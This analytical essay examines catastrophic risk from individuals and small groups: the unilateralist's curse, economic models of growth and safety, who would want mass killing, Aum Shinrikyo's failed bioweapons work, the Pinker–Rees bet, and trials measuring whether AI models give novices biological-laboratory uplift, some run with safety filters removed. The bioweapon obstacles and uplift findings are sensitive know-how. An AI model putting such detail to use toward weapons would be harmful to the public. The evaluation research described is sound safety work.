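Here w is the yearly probability that a capable person tries, c is the probability that an attempt is competent, and f is the probability that defences fail against a competent attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in 10,000 tries each year, one attempt in a hundred is competent, and defences fail one time in ten. Then p is one in ten million. With 180,000 capable people, the median survival time is about 39 years. If defences failed only one time in a hundred, it would be about 390 years.

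The risk depends on the skill of the people who would try to cause a catastrophe, rather than that of the average scientist. If those who want to kill millions are mostly bad at biology, multiplying the average scientist's skill by the average willingness will overstate the danger. AI could change this by helping those people, and it could also raise N by bringing in others who had no relevant skill.

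A state with a large nuclear arsenal has few technical obstacles to using it, and no other state can reliably stop its missiles, so its p is close to the probability that its leaders launch them, deliberately or by mistake. A lone attacker may be much more willing to cause a catastrophe and still have a far smaller p. For accidents, w is the chance of a slip, which is above zero even for people with good intentions.

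### Well-meaning people who are wrong

Even people with good intentions can cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person is too optimistic, which becomes more likely as more people are able to act. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth.

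The formula is the same as before, but p is now the chance that a given person wrongly thinks the action worthwhile. If the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person will make the mistake 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50 per cent. With twenty, it is 97 per cent.

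The numbers are more worrying when the action is much worse than that, as a catastrophe would be. At a true value of −3, a single person has about one chance in 740 of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one person does is under 3 per cent among twenty people, but 74 per cent among a thousand. An idea that almost every expert can see is terrible may therefore still be tried if enough people are able to try it. The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, but experts who read the same papers will tend to be right or wrong together.

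Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. In a more dangerous case, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The four governments thought to know the secret had each chosen to keep it.

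"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should talk to the others, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of its model, where good and bad actions are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. None of this would restrain someone who wants to do harm. Giving everyone a veto doesn't solve the problem either, because one overly pessimistic person could then block something good.

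Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have made history go better, since mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that adding more would slow progress. It allows for caution over things like weapons technology but holds that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor, though the *Progressive* case suggests otherwise.

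Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the problem matters most where institutions have not adapted to it. A chemist who overrates a new malaria drug does little harm, because years of testing will catch the mistake. Institutions are much less ready for errors involving rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Scientists defended it with internal reviews and general appeals to the value of knowledge, which were designed for ordinary research problems.

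### Whether growth can buy safety

If N and p stayed constant, however small, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Long-term survival requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future years stays finite. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that technological progress could bring this about. They consider only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

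They argue that if the danger depends on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. A stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds about 4 per cent if it lasts twenty years and 2 per cent if it lasts ten. Stopping at that stage would make catastrophe inevitable, because the risk would continue for ever.

The other part is about wealth. Their hazard rate δ, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, is

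δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky products. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard rate. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Because consumption C equals Ax, the hazard rate can also be written as δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β. If β is greater than α, the risk would fall in a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety.

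A planner chooses x to maximize welfare over time. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises. Once they are rich enough, more consumption matters less than staying alive to enjoy the future, and the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution.

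In their worked example, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall around the middle of the century. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the inputs to produce today's 0.1 per cent, so the example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

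There is some evidence that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But health spending is likely to overstate how much societies will spend on preventing catastrophes, because patients pay for their own survival, while most of the benefit from preventing a pandemic goes to other people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, although they think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending.

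The result fails under several conditions. If α is at least as large as β, no amount of growth can reduce the risk without cuts to consumption. Survival is also possible in the model only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a conventional value. In an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

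Progress in safety and in dangerous technology also has to be balanced. In one counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. A burst of progress in biology or AI without matching progress in defence would resemble this counterexample more than the main model.

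Speed also doesn't help in the same way if the danger comes from discovering new technologies rather than living with them, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a term for the speed of progress, raised to a power ζ. Without any safety policy, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if it equals 1, and raises the risk if it is above 1. A good policy can make these conditions more favourable to faster progress, but this result depends partly on their assumption that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. In the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that some positive rate of growth, possibly a high one, usually minimises the risk, so growth beyond that rate would add risk.

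According to the forum digest *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version blamed consumption for the danger, when new technology is the more likely cause. The 2024 version largely meets this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly. The assumption that policy is close to optimal is harder to defend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent people from buying enough safety, and that an advanced AI whose values became fixed before anyone recognised the danger might never correct course.

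For technologies that many people can use, the planner is the weakest part of the model. One value of x applies to the whole world, as though a single authority decided how careful everybody would be. If thousands of people can each cause a catastrophe, a rich and careful majority can pay for better defences, but the least careful person still decides whether to take the risk.

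## Who would use such power, and why most people would not

Almost nobody wants to kill millions of people. Sotos's model represents this as one small probability, the same for nearly everyone. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it leaves out who the exceptions are, what they want and whether they would be competent enough to succeed.

### Who would press the button

Torres imagines a world in which everybody can reach a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it on purpose. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. Most terrorists do not meet both conditions. Nationalists, separatists and Marxists want to change the world, so they need it to survive. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could hardly have won Northern Ireland by wrecking global society. Suicide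 bombers usually die for a group they expect to outlive them, and governments want to survive as well.

That leaves five types of agent. One is superintelligent AI, which Torres counts as an agent because it would choose its own actions. Another is rogue states, included mainly because one might impose a permanent worldwide tyranny. The other three are ecoterrorists, religious terrorists (above all those who expect an apocalypse) and "idiosyncratic actors", who have a private grievance or delusion.

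Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, are Torres's main example of idiosyncratic actors. Their propane bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks the two would have pressed the button. Torres also thinks James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, would probably have pressed one that sterilised everybody. Nobody can check these guesses, and a teenager who wants revenge on his school may have no wish to kill strangers on other continents.

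The shorter article adds negative utilitarians, who believe that the only aim of morality is to reduce suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since the dead do not suffer. This remained a theoretical problem for decades, but in 2025 a man who held the related belief that it is wrong to bring people into existence bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California.

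Real groups are hard to sort with the button test. Torres's journal article lists Islamic State among the movements that want something like the death of everyone outside the faith, but the shorter article argues that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plans to rule the Middle East. Torres knows of no notable group that has wanted to kill both itself and everybody else. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in the hope of boarding an alien spacecraft, but the cult left outsiders alone.

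This is reassuring about extinction, but a person who wants to kill a hundred million people need not be suicidal or want everybody dead. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, therefore sorts agents by four aims: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. People with the same motive can have different aims. One radical environmentalist might want fewer humans and another might want none, while Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society and let humanity live on without it. The aim also affects the choice of weapon, since someone like Kaczynski would have reason to avoid anything likely to kill everyone.

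The revised framework also includes the researcher Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", those who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Kemp argues that these are mostly large institutions, such as armed forces and fossil-fuel companies, which create the dangers without wanting the disaster. Torres thinks both these institutions and the people in Torres's own typology need attention. The institutions already have the means to cause a catastrophe, while most of the people do not.

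### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had the motive and tried for years to get the means. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with its members, some of them on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run.

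Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio under Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist. It had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should start it.

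The violence escalated gradually. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The next year, members killed the drowned man's best friend, who had tried to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes. Each crime made it harder for them to leave, because going to the police would mean incriminating themselves.

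In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a campaign for parliament and won almost no votes. This humiliation seems to have changed its aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting one. It was willing to spend millions more on unconventional weapons, and some of its ideas were absurd. Members visited the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

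The cult's biological programme was more serious. In 1990 members drove trucks around two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin. Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed what it hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later.

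Bleek's most plausible explanation for the failure is that the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. He thinks several other obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had. Seiichi Endo, who ran the programme, had studied virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria, which requires what Danzig calls "a hands-on feel" in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Contamination and poor equipment caused further trouble. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and the cult shelved its weapons work several times for fear of police raids, although the police were remarkably lax. Asahara concluded from the failures that American officials talked up bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

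The cult did make sarin, and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. CNAS counts 20 dead and thousands ill from the two attacks. Estimates of deaths in the subway attack alone range from 12 to 14. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

Aum was a rich organisation with thousands of members, a doctor and a trained virologist, and its unconventional weapons killed about 20 people. This suggests that bioterrorism is much harder than people often assume, although Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better. It is less comforting that Aum kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures, which shows that some groups have enough patience for the work. Aum also expected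 its own members to survive, so it would not have passed Torres's test for extinction and fits better among those who want to provoke an apocalyptic war.

### Skill and murderous intent

Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to start a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. People like that seldom want to kill strangers for no benefit to themselves. A disturbed loner may want to kill strangers but lacks the ability to start a plague.

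There are exceptions, such as Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Amodei stresses that neither these men nor Aum used a contagious agent, because making or obtaining one was beyond them. This explanation is less obvious for Ivins, who worked in the field and may not have wanted an epidemic.

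Amodei's fear is that AI will break the link. If everyone had "a genius in their pocket" that could guide them through each step and help when something went wrong, the loner would have the ability of the virologist without the virologist's reasons for restraint. (How far AI systems can really do this for biology is a matter for experiments.)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have the skill to start a plague and that one person in a million would want to. If skill and intent were unrelated, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that even one person had both. If all eight billion people had the skill, about 8,000 would have both. Spreading the skill would therefore raise the risk even if skilled people are no more peaceful than anyone else. If they are more peaceful, the good behaviour of biologists so far is weak evidence of how everybody else would behave with the same ability.

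Amodei offers no data for the claim that ability and motive tend not to occur together, and there is some evidence against it. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, and Torres notes that the largest group among members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, is well-educated and technologically literate men. Amodei replies that this is what one would expect if attacks are hard. Suppose only ten of a thousand would-be attackers have the necessary training, and nobody succeeds without it. Every successful attacker will then be trained, even though training is rare among people who want to attack. This explains why terrorists who carry out difficult attacks are well educated, but it works less well for a movement's ordinary members, who did not need such training to join.

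Amodei thinks the best objection is that people may not use such a weapon even if they can. Most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of careful work, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. He adds that methods of murder go in and out of fashion. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later became more common, without any new technology to explain the change.

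Amodei accepts all this but calls it "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used AI chatbots, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the 11 September hijackers were. Future weapons might also be able to target people of a particular ancestry, which could attract attackers who have no interest in indiscriminate killing. Even if the motive is extremely rare, it only has to appear once. He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as many people become able to carry one out, but that there is a serious risk of a major one over a few years.

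The point about fashion suggests that people may ignore an available weapon for a long time, but also that one famous attack could start a series of imitations. The Aum case supports Amodei's point about patience, at least for organised groups. There is hardly any evidence about lone attackers, because no disturbed and unskilled person has ever had an easy way to start an epidemic.

### Pinker's doubts and a bet with Rees

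The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of this kind are exaggerated. In 2002 Martin Rees offered a public bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. The two men set out their disagreement in a New Statesman article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

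Pinker argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that even fewer have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. Lone geniuses rarely achieve technological feats. Complex plots need helpers and tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defectors and surveillance. He also thought that a very specific and extreme kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened. The record of successful bioterrorism is short. Apart from the anthrax letters, the main case is the Rajneeshee cult's attack in Oregon in the 1980s, which sickened 751 people and killed none.

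The failure of past predictions also supports Pinker's view. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), the Tokyo attack helped persuade several senior American politicians and scholars that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack with such weapons has since killed nearly as many people as they feared. Pinker adds that false alarms can be dangerous too, and cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified partly by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

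Rees agreed that governments, and terrorists with specific aims, would hesitate to release a pathogen whose spread they could not predict. But he worried about a "deranged loner" with expertise who did not care who became infected. Most such people would fail, but one success could be too many if the damage spread around the world.

Pinker argues that few people are willing to cause a catastrophe, and that only a small fraction of them have the skill. Amodei agrees that people seldom have both the will and the skill at present, but he worries that many unskilled people may be willing, and that AI could give them the skill. AI might also replace some of the helpers whose mistakes and second thoughts now ruin plots. It would be less help in evading surveillance or avoiding accidents while making weapons at home. Pinker's argument therefore explains the past well, but it assumes that skill will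 stay scarce.

The bet did not settle much. Covid-19 killed far more than a million people, but the terms excluded natural pandemics, and the two agreed that Rees would win only if the virus had come from a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts thought it had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men thought the evidence too weak and put off the decision. In 2022, according to Ridley's *Wuhan wager*, they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had declared a laboratory leak more likely than not. They took this rule from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim…* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

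Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, acknowledged that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question of COVID's origin. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted that way. Ridley favours the leak theory, and complained that most of the agencies had expressed no view. But in Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members of a World Health Organization advisory group report that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

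Even a proven leak would have provided little evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder, because it would have been an accident. Rees's bet covered both error and terror, but Pinker's point that few people are murderous applies only to terror, since accidents need no motive. Torres calculates that if 500 people could destroy the world and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake in a decade, the chance of disaster in that decade would be about 99 per cent.

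### Malevolent leaders and fanatics

A head of government does not need laboratory skill, since other people do that work. Leaders need the ability to gain power, and some of the traits that make a person dangerous may help with that. So ability and bad intent may be correlated among leaders.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe such people using the Dark Tetrad, psychologists' term for four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everybody has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann focus on people at the extreme. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao enjoyed watching it. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and watched the film repeatedly. Machiavellian and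 narcissistic people often crave power and fame, so they may be more common among leaders than in the general population.

Althaus and Baumann expect leaders like these to take greater risks in a crisis, make threats more readily and be less interested in compromise. If such a leader controlled very advanced AI, he might ignore warnings that it was unsafe. He might also make his rule permanent, which Althaus and Baumann count as an existential risk.

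They admit that the evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and overlook them in those who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. They respond that some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, used their power quite differently. They are "only somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders make such risks worse. Pinker notes that the world has already survived Stalin and Mao with nuclear weapons, though two cases are limited evidence.

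Althaus and Baumann want to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions, but such people are difficult to detect. Psychologists mostly study those who have committed crimes or sought treatment. The most dangerous malevolent people may have good self-control and know how to seem kind, and they could lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that people cannot cheat. Even a perfect test would do little about a dictator already in office, because nobody could make him take it.

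Moral conviction, as well as cruelty, can lead to mass killing. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy making others suffer, from fanatics, who may believe that making others suffer is morally right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies three marks of a fanatical ideology: complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 had fanaticism of this kind among their main causes. The Second World War and China's Taiping Rebellion are two of the eight.

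That finding is partly built into the definition, because an ideology counts as fanatical only if its followers accept brutal violence. It also starts from the atrocities, so it does not show how many fanatical movements never did comparable harm. The essay accepts that no single factor fully explains any atrocity, and mentions instability in Weimar Germany as another cause. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that confident liberal and technocratic worldviews have also accompanied large-scale violence. In another discussion of the essay, its author replied to critics that the values of whoever holds power matter most. This seems right but incomplete, because a leader's values can change after he takes office, and a country with working courts and elections can rely on them less.

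### Changing people's motives

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that the danger extends well beyond sadists and fanatics, because human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they do not feel a million deaths as a million times worse than one. These limits did less damage when nobody could harm more than a few others. Modern technology lets people kill on a vast scale, and lets billions of people together damage the climate. They conclude that moral education may not be enough, and that scientists should look for biological ways to make people more altruistic and fair, such as drugs or genetic changes.

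The bioethicist John Harris objects that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away the freedom that gives good behaviour its moral value. In practice, the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer, and if a few attackers are enough to cause a catastrophe, making the average person kinder will not prevent it. A compulsory programme might reach everyone, but whoever ran it would have enormous power over the rest. Accidents would also remain because, as Torres observes, there is no sign that kinder people make fewer mistakes.

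Ćirković argues that membership of the group Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual can change, and that totalitarianism creates a significant part of it. He names this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities then brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later makes contact with an alien civilisation, she invites it to invade the Earth.

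Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes produce dangerous people in two ways. Some followers come to revel in destruction, as in the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", and some victims lose their empathy and turn against the world. He wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and to deradicalise the people they have damaged. He also warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to stop attackers becomes oppressive and creates more of them.

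The idea is plausible, but the main evidence for it is a novel. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire whose radicalism comes from environmentalism. Among the real cases, Kaczynski, Ivins and the Columbine killers all grew up in the United States, and Aum arose in democratic Japan. Ćirković uses "totalitarianism" broadly enough to include ideologies as well as governments, so he might count Aum's own doctrine, but then his claim amounts to little more than that extreme ideologies produce extremists. Totalitarian states may still have produced many people like Ye but watched them too closely for any to act.

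Other writers agree that the number of willing people can change. Torres expected climate change and the loss of species to produce more ecoterrorists and apocalyptic movements, since people under severe stress often turn to visions of the end of the world. *Beyond Misuse* similarly argues that AI, by disrupting labour markets and established authority, is creating conditions that have historically preceded political violence. If so, AI could increase both the number of people who want to do harm and what each of them can do.

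## Whether AI lets unskilled people build biological weapons

Researchers have mostly used biology to test Amodei's fear that AI could supply the skill a would-be attacker lacks. One reason is the self-replication that worried Joy. When Europeans colonised the Americas, their diseases killed far more people than their guns did. One epidemic killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

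The materials are also cheap. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that much of the science is public and that laboratory kits sell online for a few hundred dollars. The main obstacle has been skill. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the know-how gained by doing laboratory work and watching others do it, such as recognizing that a dish of cells is unhealthy. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist lacked it when he worked with bacteria.

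Early studies of whether AI could make up for this were reassuring. RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI each ran one with models of about GPT-4's generation, which are now long out of date. Neither study found that using the models gave people a statistically significant advantage in planning biological attacks over people who had only the internet.

### A trial in a working laboratory

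The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, internet access and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

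The participants worked for eight weeks, four hours a day, without human guidance. Their five tasks together imitated the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slightly lower chance of success with AI) to 2.6 times.

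The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but far fewer people finished. With only nine finishers in total, the trial had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could do the whole job alone. Earlier laboratory studies are even weaker evidence because they had ten or fewer participants or were brief.

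### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Some people took the result as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others thought the models had not been good enough. To find out which was right, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, went through the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what they found.

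One of the core tasks included a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right. Only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, went on to succeed in the laboratory, which made it look as though most had failed because of poor technique. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had carried out a plan that could never have worked, often after the AI had given them wrong advice. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 per cent.

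That figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who got the planning right may also have been better at lab work. But most of those with a workable plan still failed, so both explanations seem partly right. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

### Why AI does better on written tests

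Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 novices with technical backgrounds to do a computing task with or without AI. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI.

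AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had scores for both groups. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the written results come from just ten novices. AI made no clear difference on a long virology problem for which everyone had the key scientific paper.

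The best-known of the tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 difficult questions about what to do when experiments go wrong. Experts average about 22 per cent. Zhang's novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it. The latest models score far higher when they answer alone, and OpenAI's newest flagship model got about 61 per cent in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In many of Zhang's tests, too, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help.

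A model can outscore virologists on a test and still be of little help in a laboratory. One explanation is that experts write the test questions, so each question already describes the problem in the right technical terms. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then recognise a bad answer. Some of the necessary knowledge is also easier to show than to write down. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the AI. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

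A test also scores each answer separately, whereas one bad step can ruin weeks of laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another AI developer, therefore treats the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that one of the models available in the 2025 trial, OpenAI's o3, had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities. Novices who could use it still finished no more often than those who couldn't. Higher test scores since then are therefore weak evidence that a trial of current models would turn out differently. The stronger evidence is that newer models no longer make certain mistakes that ruined people's work. Novices have also had another year to learn how to use AI. A repeat of the trial would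 probably find a larger benefit, but the existing evidence doesn't show how large.

### The developers' own trials

AI companies also run trials, but these are small and mostly measure the quality of written plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, but omitted OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-4. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude notably improved the plans and that this was one reason Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

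More recent trials have used trained biologists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report published with the model) describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write out a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. Twelve people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, while ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Six people with only the internet produced significantly worse procedures than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt contained two of the 18 errors.

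Groups this small can give odd results. Biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The typical specialist thought it would save an expert meaningful time. None gave it the top rating, which was for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Several noticed that it helped most with subjects they knew least about, which might mean that novices would gain the most. However, one specialist warned that people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

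Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, saves more time than Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from its system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Most participants said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", which a beginner would struggle to catch.

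### Which thresholds the newest models have crossed

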